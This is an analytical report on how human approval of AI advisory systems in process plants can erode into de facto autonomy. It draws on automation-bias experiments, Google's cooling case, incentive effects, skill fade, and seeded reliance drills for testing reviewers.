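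The 88-student experiment contained only one clear case of someone who knew about the contrary evidence and followed the aid anyway. There is more evidence from outside process control, but it's harder to interpret.

Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which pilots had to respond to ice on either the wings or the tail. When the automated aid was wrong, the pilots often followed its advice even though they could feel the aircraft moving in a way that contradicted it. They may have noticed these cues but trusted the aid more, or they may not have noticed them.

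The paper *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* discusses two incidents from the 2003 Iraq War in which operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system fired on a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Investigators found that the operators had followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, although they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. The operators were making real decisions, but two incidents in combat don't establish how common such decisions are in a control room.

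Operators sometimes have good reason to discount evidence. If the last laboratory sample is nine days old and the analyser passed its calibration yesterday, it is reasonable to believe the analyser. If that judgement turns out badly, an investigator who knows the outcome may mistake it for automation bias. The investigator needs to know what the operator saw and why they preferred one source, which is another reason to record the grounds for a decision when it is made.

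### What people learn from one failure

The 88-student experiment also tested whether people check more carefully after seeing the aid make a mistake. Half the participants saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All participants then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end.

Nine of the 44 people who had not seen the aid make an earlier mistake approved its final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. The researchers had warned everyone that the aid could fail, so seeing a failure had an effect that the warning did not. The difference is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because there were only 11 errors.

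The number of correct diagnoses people saw before the wrong one made no significant difference to whether they approved it. Among those who had not seen an earlier mistake, six of 22 approved the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 approved it after 20 correct ones. This doesn't support the common view that a long run of good advice makes people careless. But an adviser in a plant may be right thousands of times before it makes a serious mistake, and two hours in a simulator can't show how people respond to that.

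Manzey and colleagues also asked the participants with the longer sessions how much they trusted the aid. Trust fell sharply after the early mistake and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Participants' checking did not decline as their trust returned. Those who had seen the early mistake opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others, and did not take significantly longer to decide. A manager who saw trust returning in a survey near the end might have wrongly concluded that these participants had become less careful.

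People learn a narrow lesson from a failure. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, half the participants had trained with an aid that failed to raise an alarm for two of ten faults. The others had only heard that failures were possible. When the aid first missed a fault in the main test, 18% of the first group did not notice the fault, compared with 80% of the second. At the next missed fault, the figures were 18% and 22%, because by then both groups had experienced one.

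The training with missed alarms did not reduce approvals of the wrong diagnosis, which were about equally common in both groups. In an earlier study by the same research team, participants who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch more closely for faults that the aid had failed to report. An operator whose adviser once failed to warn that the column was flooding may watch for flooding from then on and still approve a steam cut based on a faulty analyser.

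These results seem to conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's review, which says that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two of the 44 people who had seen an early mistake still approved the next one. A site can make reviewers more careful by using deliberate failures, but it would need to include each kind of mistake its adviser can make.

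### Faster responses with an AI adviser

The aids in these experiments were much simpler than a modern AI adviser. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested a more advanced system on the simulated formaldehyde plant. The 48 volunteers, mostly students, made up two of the four groups in the larger 92-person experiment. All 48 had on-screen procedures, and 25 also had the AI.

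The AI used a probabilistic model of the plant to detect a fault, predict conditions up to ten minutes ahead and recommend a range for each setting. A controller trained by reinforcement learning then suggested an exact value. The software used that value only if it fell within the recommended range.

The table shows how many seconds the participants took, on average, to make their first control action.

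| Fault | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control | 276 | 107 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 |
| Heat recovery temperature | 190 | 117 |

The difference for the heat recovery fault, the hardest of the three, was not statistically significant. Participants who used the AI also reported less frustration, though their overall workload scores were about the same.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured situation awareness, a person's grasp of what the process is doing and what it will do next. The AI group scored lower on questions they answered during each scenario, but the groups did not differ significantly on a questionnaire they filled in afterwards. The researchers suggest that people may have relied too much on the AI and so understood the situation less well.

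The AI group's lower awareness scores may also be due to the timing of the questions. *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers questioned the AI group right after specific actions, but the other participants at set times, mostly in the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes. Someone who has just changed a valve setting may answer differently from someone who has been watching a trend. The lower scores are therefore weak evidence that the AI reduced awareness.

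Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, treat the AI's suggested values as "ideally optimal" and measure participants partly by how closely they followed those values. They do not describe giving any deliberately wrong advice, so the experiment can't show whether people would have caught a bad recommendation.

The AI's first advice did not always solve the problem. It first attributed the nitrogen fault to a control valve, then changed its diagnosis when it re-evaluated the plant ten seconds later. For the heat recovery fault, it first recommended manual control of the cooling water, and when that failed, it advised the participant to call the supervisor. Accepting the first suggestion without thinking did little harm, because the software soon corrected its advice.

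The faster reactions therefore show that good advice can save time, but not that people were reviewing it.

### When following the advice is right

An operator who usually follows good advice may be behaving sensibly, because such advice has clear benefits. In the 56-student experiment, the groups with an aid diagnosed nearly 100% of faults correctly while the aid was working, compared with about 91% for the unaided group. The aided groups also identified faults faster and reported a lower workload.

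These results allow a rough estimate of how bad an aid can be before people would do better without it. Suppose people with an aid are always right when it is right, and approve 43% of its mistakes. If the aid is wrong in a share p of cases, the share of correct decisions is

1 − 0.43p

Unaided participants were right 91% of the time. Aided participants would be right equally often if the aid were wrong about 21% of the time, so the aid would improve the average decision if it were wrong less often than that.

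Suppose the aid is wrong in 1% of cases. Over 1,000 faults, unaided people would make about 90 mistakes, people who reviewed the aid's advice would make about four, and people who approved everything would make ten. Human review would prevent about six of the ten mistakes, which is useful but much less than a site would expect if it assumed reviewers caught nearly everything. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious, but in a plant, one of the remaining four could cause more damage than the other three together.

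Rejecting good advice is the opposite error. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call the neglect of useful automation "disuse" and say that false alarms commonly cause it. They explain that designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is.

Suppose an AI system checks pumps for early signs of failure, and 1% of the pumps it checks are failing. It gives a warning for 95% of the failing pumps and 5% of the healthy ones. In 10,000 checks, it would warn about 95 failing pumps and 495 healthy ones. Only 16% of its warnings would be correct, although a supplier could truthfully describe it as 95% accurate. An operator who had inspected five healthy pumps in a row might well ignore the next warning, even if that pump was about to fail.

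One participant in the formaldehyde experiment may have rejected advice that would have helped. Abbas and colleagues describe a student who relied on the on-screen procedures instead of the AI and failed to bring the plant under control. Afterwards, this student gave the AI a higher trust score than another participant who had followed its advice, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the student thought the AI's advice would have worked better. Participants who departed further from the AI's suggestions took longer to recover the plant, but this is only a correlation, and people who were already struggling may have found the suggestions harder to follow.

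Telling operators to be more sceptical could lead them to approve fewer wrong recommendations but reject more correct ones. A more useful aim is for reviewers to reject wrong recommendations more often than correct ones. An operator who rejects one recommendation in ten at random is no better at this than one who approves them all, and loses the benefit of the correct recommendations they reject.

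### From students to experienced crews

Most of the direct evidence comes from students who had trained for a day or two. Neither the life-support experiments nor the formaldehyde experiment tested how licensed plant operators respond to wrong AI advice. Manzey and colleagues point out that engineering students resemble the people who run such systems, but that the experimental sessions lasted hours, while the effects of relying on automation usually develop over months or years.

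Experienced operators have some advantages over students choosing repairs for an imaginary space capsule. They know how their unit normally behaves, so they often have an expectation to compare with the recommendation. They can call a field operator or ask a colleague. They also have to deal with the results of a bad decision, whereas the students lost nothing by ordering the wrong repair.

Experience doesn't seem to prevent automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found it in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss a problem because the automation hadn't alerted them to it. These omission errors are different from approving bad advice, and Bahner and colleagues found that people who made one kind of error were no more likely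 to make the other, so the pilots' result is only indirect evidence about reviewers.

The closest evidence from professional plant operators does not involve AI. Andersen, Kozin and Maier (2018), in *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios*, re-analysed recordings of five licensed nuclear crews in a simulator in Norway. The crews faced two emergencies that their written procedures did not fully cover. In one emergency, a large leak in one steam generator hid the effects of a smaller leak in another, so the crew had to look for information that the procedure did not require.

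The researchers found signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports an existing belief, and found that the procedures strengthened the biases they saw. An AI diagnosis could have a similar effect by giving a crew an early explanation that they then try to confirm. However, the study had only five crews, and the simulated plant differed from the ones they normally ran, a difference that itself caused some errors.

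Real plants also differ from the experiments in ways that could make errors more common. The researchers told the students to verify every diagnosis, and each student watched only one process. An operator may run three units and may have gone months without seeing the adviser make a mistake.

Setpoint advice is also harder to check than the diagnoses in these experiments. A faulty valve in the simulated capsule produced a definite pattern, and a participant who opened the right two to four readings could know that the aid was wrong. The operator considering a steam cut has an analyser that might read 10 ppm low, an old laboratory sample and a prediction with its own error. Even an operator who checked all three carefully could not be sure that the recommendation was wrong.

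## How advisory systems become autonomous in practice

The experiments on wrong advice lasted a few hours, but an AI adviser in a plant may run for years. In that time, the site may openly switch to closed-loop control, or the adviser may become autonomous in practice without any announcement, while operators still press "approve" but no longer affect what the plant does.

An unannounced shift from advisory to autonomous control can leave a plant less protected than an announced one. Engineers who know that the software will act alone can narrow its limits and give it a safe way to hand back control. They have little reason to do either if the procedure still requires a person to check every change.

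### Google's announced move

Google's data centre cooling is a well-documented case of an announced move from advisory to autonomous control. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind tested a system that recommended cooling settings, which staff reviewed and entered by hand. Google (2016) reported that cooling used 40% less energy in a test at a live data centre. Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the AI now controlled the cooling directly at several sites.

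The idea came from the operators. They told the developers that they had learned some better practices from the advice, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment, but that carrying it out took "too much operator effort and supervision". In the 2024 Sequoia Capital podcast *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, who led the work, said the operators were tired of checking their email about every 15 minutes for the next recommendation and then typing it in.

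According to Gao, DeepMind executive Mustafa Suleyman and Joe Kava, who ran Google's data centres, decided to automate the system fully. Kava says in the news article *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) that managers trusted the advisory system and had few concerns about giving an AI more control.

The new system acted every five minutes. *Google reveals AI system taking charge of its data centres* (Young, 2018) quotes Google operator Dan Fuenffinger as saying that automation allowed finer and more frequent changes with fewer mistakes. Gamble and Gao say they kept the AI within a narrower operating range for safety, which limited the savings. The savings were about 12% at launch and 30% nine months later, though the measure may differ from the one behind the 40% in the earlier test.

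Gamble and Gao do not report how often operators had rejected the advice or whether they were right to do so. The managers' trust could have come from careful review or just from lower energy bills.

One of Gao's stories shows how a good result can discourage objections. In the first test, at a data centre in Iowa, he and the operators found the AI's choices so strange that they thought it had learned the wrong thing. They tried them anyway, and energy use fell sharply. Trying them was reasonable in a supervised test that kept the usual temperature limits. But the operators learned that their objection had been wrong, and someone who learns that several times may stop objecting.

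### Later reports on the same technology

A later project shows what a site can lose when a person stops reviewing proposed changes. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the use of a similar algorithm to control cooling on a university campus and in a mixed-use commercial building. It cut energy use by about 9% and 13%, respectively, compared with conventional controllers.

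The managers of these buildings could easily tell whether a situation broke a constraint, but they struggled to list every constraint in advance. The team eventually wrote down 59 constraints on the AI's actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. Some combinations left the AI with no permitted action, so the team had to work out with the managers which constraints were necessary.

When an AI system only advises, a reviewer can apply unwritten constraints case by case. An announced move to autonomous operation at least prompts engineers to ask what those constraints are. If the reviewer instead gradually stops checking the system's proposals, the plant loses that knowledge without anyone having tried to record it.

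It is less clear how Google's own system works today. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that the controller uses that method. Data Centre Magazine (2026) still attributes the 40% figure to a deployment across Google's global fleet, but Gao says it came from a pilot at a couple of data centres, where people still carried out the recommendations.

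### When there isn't enough time to check

Suppose an advisory system in a chemical plant makes a recommendation every five minutes, or 144 in a 12-hour shift. Checking each one for three minutes would take 60% of the shift. If alarms, calls to field crews and the shift handover leave only two hours for checking, the operator can either check 40 recommendations properly and approve the other 104 unread, or spend 50 seconds on each, and the log will contain 144 decisions in both cases.

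Suppose also that 1% of the recommendations are wrong and a proper check catches 60% of those. Over 100 shifts, the adviser makes 14,400 recommendations, 144 of them wrong. If operators checked them all properly, they would stop about 86 wrong ones and let about 58 through. If they properly checked only 40 a shift, chosen at random, they would stop about 24 and let 120 through. With no review, all 144 would get through, so checking only 40 a shift would bring the plant close to closed-loop operation without any change to its procedures.

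Cutting back on checks can be a sensible response to the workload. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an influential paper on the human role in industrial control, cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, so checking the computer only added to their work.

Bainbridge, a psychologist, argues that a person monitoring a computer's decisions has "an impossible task". The computer works faster and considers more variables, so the person cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if a company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

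This argument is overstated for slow processes where operators have independent evidence. An operator can compare a distillation column's analyser reading with a laboratory result without repeating the optimiser's calculation. The argument is stronger for a system like the one Luo and colleagues built, which scored about 100,000 possible combinations of up to 12 settings every five minutes. A reviewer could still check the sensors and the limits, but not whether the system had chosen the best combination.

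### Why rejecting advice looks like a fault

Reviewers also reject some good recommendations. Suppose the operators in this plant have time to check every recommendation, and reject 2% of the good ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The table shows the results over 100 shifts.

| | Rejected | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 86 | 58 |
| Good recommendations | 285 | 13,971 |

Of the 371 rejections, 285 (77%) are of good advice. The operators are 30 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a good one, but most of their rejections are still mistaken because good recommendations are 99 times as common. A manager who investigated the rejections could easily misread this as a sign that the operators were too suspicious.

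A more accurate adviser would make the operators seem worse at reviewing, even if their skill stayed the same. If only 0.1% of its recommendations were wrong and the operators reviewed them just as well, 97% of their rejections would be of good advice.

The financial reports could be just as misleading. Suppose every recommendation is predicted to save €100, but each wrong one would cost €500. A report on missed savings would show €37,100 for the 371 rejections, because it would include the predicted savings from the wrong recommendations. The savings actually lost would be about €28,500. The operators would also have prevented about €43,200 in damage, but no report would show it because the damage never happened.

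Review would therefore save this plant about €14,700 over 100 shifts, not counting the cost of the operators' time. But the checks would take 720 hours, so each hour would save only about €20. If none of the errors could do serious damage, the plant might do better with fewer recommendations, or by openly assessing whether the loop could be closed. If even one in a thousand wrong recommendations caused a €5 million accident, the average cost of a wrong one would rise to about €5,500, and careful review would be well worth the time.

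### Acceptance rates and production targets

The acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers approve, is easy to calculate but is a poor measure of performance because it doesn't show whether they reject the right ones. A perfect reviewer would have a rate of 99%, and so would someone who rejected one recommendation in 100 at random. The rate is 97.4% for the operators in the table and 100% for someone who approves everything.

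Suppose a manager set a target of 99% acceptance. Operators would have to cut their rejections from 371 to 144 over 100 shifts, and the easiest way would be to accept recommendations they doubted. The manager would see the acceptance rate rise by 1.6 percentage points, but if operators cut correct and mistaken rejections in the same proportion, they would stop only about 33 wrong recommendations instead of 86.

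A site can create similar pressure to approve without a target. Imubit's *Closing the performance gap in day-to-day refinery operations* describes well-run advisory systems in which shift supervisors record their reasoning when they depart from the advice. These records are valuable, but writing them makes rejecting slower than approving. The site could also ask for a short reason for a random sample of approvals, so that approving isn't always quicker.

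Budgets can also discourage operators from overriding an adviser. Suppose the adviser helps operators cut a distillation column's steam from 12.0 to 11.5 tonnes an hour, and next year's budget assumes 11.5. In the first year, an operator who doubted the analyser and went back to 12.0 would only have given up a bonus. In the second year, the same decision would put the column 4% over its steam budget. Managers could remove that pressure by excluding the extra steam from the crew's results while a technician checks the analyser.

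These effects follow from the incentives, but their size would vary from site to site. A plant could estimate their size by comparing rejections before and after a new target, as long as the advisory system had not changed.

### Fading skills

Bainbridge's best-known argument is that automation weakens the skills people need when it fails. Manual skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automated process may handle it like a beginner. They may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth, then struggle to tell whether the equipment or the correction is at fault.

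Operators' knowledge of how a process behaves also fades. Bainbridge says that people build it by trying things and seeing the results, and that classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. Keeping a person in the approval step doesn't solve this, because someone following advice gets no practice in working out what to do. She also notes that making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee their attention, since they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators can likewise click "approve" without paying attention to the proposed change.

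Operators' ability to catch bad advice may take years to decline. Bainbridge warned that the automated plants of her time relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not have. Similarly, the first crew to use an AI adviser can judge its advice against their own years of running the process. A crew hired five years later may have learned the process mainly from the adviser. That crew would be less likely to notice a bad recommendation, even though the approval procedure had not changed.

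Some later evidence supports her. Chemical Processing's podcast *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* discusses research on the conventional control software that many plants already use. Its guest says that some plants occasionally switch this software off so that operators can practise, but that the lost savings make this very expensive training. The guest also suggests that skills fade in less than four months, which makes practice harder to schedule.

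The clearest figures come from medicine. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* reports on a 2025 study of colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Before the doctors began using an AI aid, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. After they began using it, they found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

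The study was observational, and The ASCO Post's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in endoscopists* reports the researchers' caution that something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from diagnosing a faulty column. Still, the result suggests experienced professionals can lose skill, so hiring experienced reviewers may not be enough.

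Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that isn't feasible. An easier option with an AI adviser would be to hide some recommendations until the operator has written down their own choice. This would also show whether the operator's judgement still differed from the software's.

Not all operators drift towards accepting automation. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators switching the process to manual. Those operators may have been wrong about the controls, but they clearly still believed they could run the plant themselves.

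### Advisory mode as a sales stage

Some suppliers present advisory mode as a step towards closed-loop control. Imubit, which sells AI optimisation to refineries and other process plants, recommends three stages. The AI first makes recommendations that operators evaluate, then carries out changes within limits the operators set, and finally runs autonomously within a validated operating range. The company advises customers to start in advisory mode so that staff "build trust through experience".

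Starting in advisory mode is sensible. Google did the same, and a few months of advice can reveal bad sensors and missing limits while a person can still stop a change. Imubit's article on refineries says that a plant can progress to closed loop "once crews trust the moves". The problem with this test is that operators who have checked 10,000 recommendations and operators who have stopped checking may both say they trust the adviser. Both would also have a high acceptance rate, so a plant that has become autonomous in practice because operators stopped checking could look ready for a formal move to closed loop.

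Imubit says operators in well-run deployments compare a recommendation with the move they would have made and learn from the differences. As a better test, a site could ask its operators for examples of recommendations they had rejected, with evidence that the rejections were right. If no operator could give an example after a year, either the adviser had been very good or nobody had been checking it, and the site would need to find out which.

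The company also expects crews to come to share a view of how the plant behaves, so that yields vary less from shift to shift. This could well raise profits, but it would also remove a useful comparison. If one crew runs a column differently and gets a purer product, engineers have a reason to question the model. Once every crew follows the adviser, engineers would have to run deliberate trials to learn the same thing.

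A site can also stay in advisory mode indefinitely if it and its supplier plan for that. They would have to limit recommendations to the number operators can check, and keep paying for training and staff. A site that treats advisory mode as temporary has less reason to spend that money, but may still remain in it for years because nobody has proposed the next step.

### Experion Cognition and wider responsibilities

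Honeywell (2026) announced its Experion Cognition control platform on 9 June 2026, after a live demonstration at Borouge International's petrochemical site in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. A year earlier, Honeywell (2025) had described the joint project as the industry's first AI-driven control room designed for full-scale, real-time operation. Honeywell planned to start selling the platform in the third quarter of 2026.

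The platform makes both "recommendations and automated decisions", and the announcement does not specify which actions need approval. It also says the software can let an operator take on more responsibilities by dealing with abnormal situations before they develop. Suppose an operator already has one adviser that makes 144 recommendations a shift, and takes on a second unit with a similar adviser. Properly checking all 288 recommendations, at three minutes each, would take 14.4 hours, which is longer than the 12-hour shift. The new roster would make full review impossible even if both advisers officially remained in advisory mode.

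Operators may also have too little time to check each proposal. Honeywell reports that in several pilots the platform predicted alarm incidents an average of five to ten minutes ahead. A three-minute check would leave two to seven minutes for the corrective action to work. That may be enough to start a standby pump, but in a slow process the operator might have to approve the action immediately or let the alarm happen.

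Honeywell presents the platform as a partial answer to a real problem, the retirement of experienced operators. It says less experienced staff could run plants "with comparable knowledge as that of a seasoned veteran". The software may well help new operators make better decisions than they would alone, as correct advice did for the students in Manzey and colleagues' experiments. But operators need knowledge that the software does not give them to recognise wrong advice, and the announcement gives no results on how new operators respond when the advice is wrong.

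A site that plans to give operators more units should treat the new roster as a change to how recommendations are reviewed. Before approving it, managers can multiply the expected number of recommendations by the time a proper check takes. If the total does not fit into the shift, they can reduce the number of recommendations, keep current staffing levels, or propose closed-loop control for specific tasks.

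### What incident reports can reveal

The argument that human approval can stop working as a check without anyone noticing is based on experience with older automation, experiments and arithmetic. Accident investigations have not yet established how often this happens with AI advisers in plants. AI advice did not cause the explosions at Texas City and Geismar or the blackouts of 2003 and 2025.

Incident reports may also miss the problem. An accurate report on the night-shift condenser error, for example, could name the sensor and the operator without mentioning AI, so a search for accidents involving AI might not find it. If the control system recorded only the new cooling-water flow under the operator's name, the change would look like the operator's own. A low count of incidents attributed to AI advice would therefore be weak evidence that reviewers were catching errors.

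Sites can make later investigations more useful by asking on their incident forms whether software recommended the action, which version of the model produced the recommendation and how long the operator took to approve it. Investigators should also look at the previous few hundred recommendations. If operators had approved several similar errors that happened to do no harm, the review had stopped working before the accident.

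## Testing whether review still works

When operators approve 98% of an adviser's recommendations, the adviser may be excellent or the operators may have stopped reading. The acceptance rate, A, depends on three quantities that a site usually doesn't know:

A = (1 − w)(1 − f) + w × m

Here w is the share of recommendations that are wrong, f is the share of good ones that reviewers reject, and m is the miss rate, the share of wrong ones that reviewers approve. At an acceptance rate of 98%, the miss rate is zero if reviewers reject all the wrong recommendations and no others, or 98% if they reject at random.

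To estimate the miss rate, a site needs recommendations it knows are wrong. It can find a few in its own records and create the rest.

### What a site's own records can show

Review time is most useful when engineers compare it with the difficulty of the advice. They can label a recommendation as hard if it moves the plant close to a limit or relies on an instrument that is due for calibration. If operators spend about 50 seconds on easy and hard recommendations alike, they are probably not adjusting their checks. Longer times on hard recommendations are a better sign, but an operator who stops to answer an alarm also takes longer. In the life-support experiments, reading times did not show who would miss an error until the aid was wrong.

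A log of the data that reviewers open also gives limited evidence of whether review works. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, recorded how 93 people used an imperfect AI dashboard to choose job applicants. Those who opened more pages of detail tended to choose more suitable applicants, with a correlation of 0.49 in the first task and 0.34 in the second. At 0.49, the page count explains about a quarter of the variation in results.

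The researchers had warned one group that the system could make errors. In the first task, this group opened about 15 detail pages on average, compared with eight in the control group, but its choices were not significantly better in either task.

It also matters which data reviewers open. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people supervised an AI coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of producing evidence that could expose a fault. For the distillation column, opening the same trend display every time would be a generic check. When the advice relies on a doubtful analyser, the log should show whether the operator opened the laboratory result.

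Sorting rejections by reason shows which kinds of error reviewers look for. Suppose operators rejected 60 recommendations in a quarter because of bad timing and none because of a doubtful instrument. The instruments may all have been working, or the operators may not have been checking them, so an engineer has to compare the log with the calibration records. If a technician discovers that the analyser read low for six days, every steam cut approved in those days is a natural test of the reviewers. Such cases are at least as realistic as any invented error, but a site may get only a few a year.

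Comparing shifts can show that crews apply different standards, but not which crew is right. Agreement can also mislead, because two crews that each approve 98% of recommendations at random will agree on about 96% of them (0.98² + 0.02²). A better test is to give both crews the same 20 past cases, some with known errors, and have them answer independently.

Engineers can check the operator's stated reason for a rejection, and they can also run the recorded conditions through a physics-based simulation to see what the rejected move would have done. If a move would be safe even if the operator was right to reject it, the site can also try it later under supervision. The site should choose these trials at random, because engineers would otherwise tend to pick the moves that look most promising. Even a complete study of rejections would miss wrong advice that operators approved.

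*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with tests of whether people detect and override wrong outputs, as ways to check human oversight under the EU's AI Act. A checklist is less work and can confirm that the reviewer has had training and that a stop button exists, but a site could pass it even if its reviewers caught nothing. Testing gives better evidence, but it takes expertise, and a site may have to repeat it after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest testing where a checklist leaves doubt. That is always the case at a plant that relies on human approval to prevent harm, because a checklist doesn't measure how often reviewers miss wrong outputs.

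### Building a realistic error

A seeded test checks whether reviewers notice a deliberately wrong recommendation, which is kept from reaching the plant. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, compare such tests to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. The paper proposes the drills and outlines a randomised trial to find out whether they reduce over-reliance, but it reports no results.

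Experiments with planted errors have exposed weaknesses even in experienced reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

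Hunter and colleagues call people over-reliant only if they follow advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. A fair test therefore needs an error that a competent operator could find with the evidence and time available. Before using a case, the site can ask two engineers to solve it without seeing the AI's recommendation. If neither finds a better answer than the AI's, an operator who misses the error hasn't necessarily been careless.

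The adviser can produce the most convincing errors for these tests. An engineer takes real readings from last year, lowers the analyser value by 40 ppm and lets the optimiser recalculate. The optimiser then proposes a steam cut that fits the false reading, with a matching prediction and explanation. If the engineer had just typed in a different steam flow, operators might have spotted the mismatch with the explanation without checking the analyser.

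The tests should cover each way the adviser can fail, such as a faulty instrument, a missing limit, equipment under repair or an outdated price, because people who have seen one kind of failure don't necessarily watch for others. The errors should also range from slight to obvious, because missing an obvious one is a stronger sign of over-reliance.

### Keeping the error away from the plant

A simulator is the safest place for a seeded test. Engineers can falsify any reading and let operators see the consequences of a bad decision. But operators know they are in an exercise and expect something to go wrong, so they will probably check more carefully than they do at work.

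A test on the live display is more realistic than one in a separate training environment, but also more dangerous. Hunter and colleagues say the choice depends on how sure the organisers are that they can stop a test before it does harm, and that for nuclear command and control only a separate environment is acceptable. Plants should apply the same restriction to tests involving moves near a safety limit, and grid operators should apply it to tests involving switching actions.

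On the live display, approving a test recommendation should only write to a log. The control system should also reject any command that carries a test label, so that a single software fault can't let a test value through. Neither measure helps if operators type accepted values into the controls themselves, as Google's staff did in 2016. Then the screen has to reveal the test as soon as the operator presses "approve", and the test value should do little harm if the operator enters it anyway.

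A live test should never change a real measurement on the screen, because the operator may be using that measurement for another decision. Live tests therefore suit errors that the operator can catch by checking true information, such as a proposed feed increase that needs a pump now under repair. Tests that use false instrument readings should be run in the simulator.

The software should hold tests back during alarms, start-ups and shift handovers, and let the supervisor suspend them at any time. It should withdraw a test that nobody answers, so that the next shift doesn't act on it. Because the test system adds software to the control room, the site needs to put it through management of change.

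### Testing without teaching distrust

Seeded tests could make reviewers too suspicious. Herrmann warns that permanent suspicion of an AI system creates unnecessary work and makes people and software perform worse together. Hunter and colleagues add that staff may become anxious about being tricked or turn to AI tools that nobody monitors. They recommend a debriefing after every test, and a simple warning as the first response to a failure. If many people fail, the organisation should consider changing the process or even removing the AI.

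A site can measure excessive suspicion by mixing good recommendations that look unusual into the same simulator session as the bad ones. Suppose that after a year of tests, the share of bad recommendations that operators miss falls from 20% to 10%, but the share of good ones they reject rises from 2% to 15%. The operators have become more likely to reject any recommendation, good or bad, and the site may be losing more than it gains.

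Operators should know that the tests exist and who sees the results, but not when a test will happen. If a failed test led to discipline, operators would have good reason to warn each other about tests.

### False threats in airport baggage

Airport security routinely uses seeded tests. In threat image projection, which many countries require, software inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners get feedback that their ordinary work rarely provides. They also see threats more often, which matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, detection is worse when 2% of images contain a target than when 50% do.

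The same effect makes a simulator session overstate how well plant operators catch wrong recommendations. If a third of the recommendations in a session are wrong, operators will probably catch a larger share of the wrong ones than they would in a control room where one in 100 is wrong.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) examined the system at a European airport where screeners detected 88% of the false threats on average. Fifty-one professional screeners rated 600 of the images and considered 34% unrealistic, either because the threat looked badly inserted or because they thought no terrorist would have put it there. The share was 65% for threats among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats in a bag.

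Unrealistic threats are probably easier to find, so Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% likely overestimates how often screeners would detect real ones. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who find more false threats also do better in a separate certification test. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

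A plant should therefore ask operators after each test whether the recommendation looked fake, and report results separately for the ones that seemed real. Ranking individual operators would be harder than ranking screeners, because an operator might see only a few tests a year.

Someone also has to collect the results. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that individual airports had not been submitting complete false-threat results to the national database, although policy required it. The gaps made it harder for the security agency to use the data to improve training. The agency issued new procedures in October 2016.

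### How many tests are enough

Suppose reviewers miss a share p of seeded errors, and each test is independent of the others. The chance that they miss none in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be confident that the miss rate is below p, the site wants a clean result to be unlikely if the rate were really that high. If α is the largest acceptable chance of being fooled in this way, the requirement is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

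Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(α). Because ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. If p is 0.10, the formula gives 28.4, so the site needs 29 tests without a miss. If p is 0.05, it gives 58.4, so the site needs 59.

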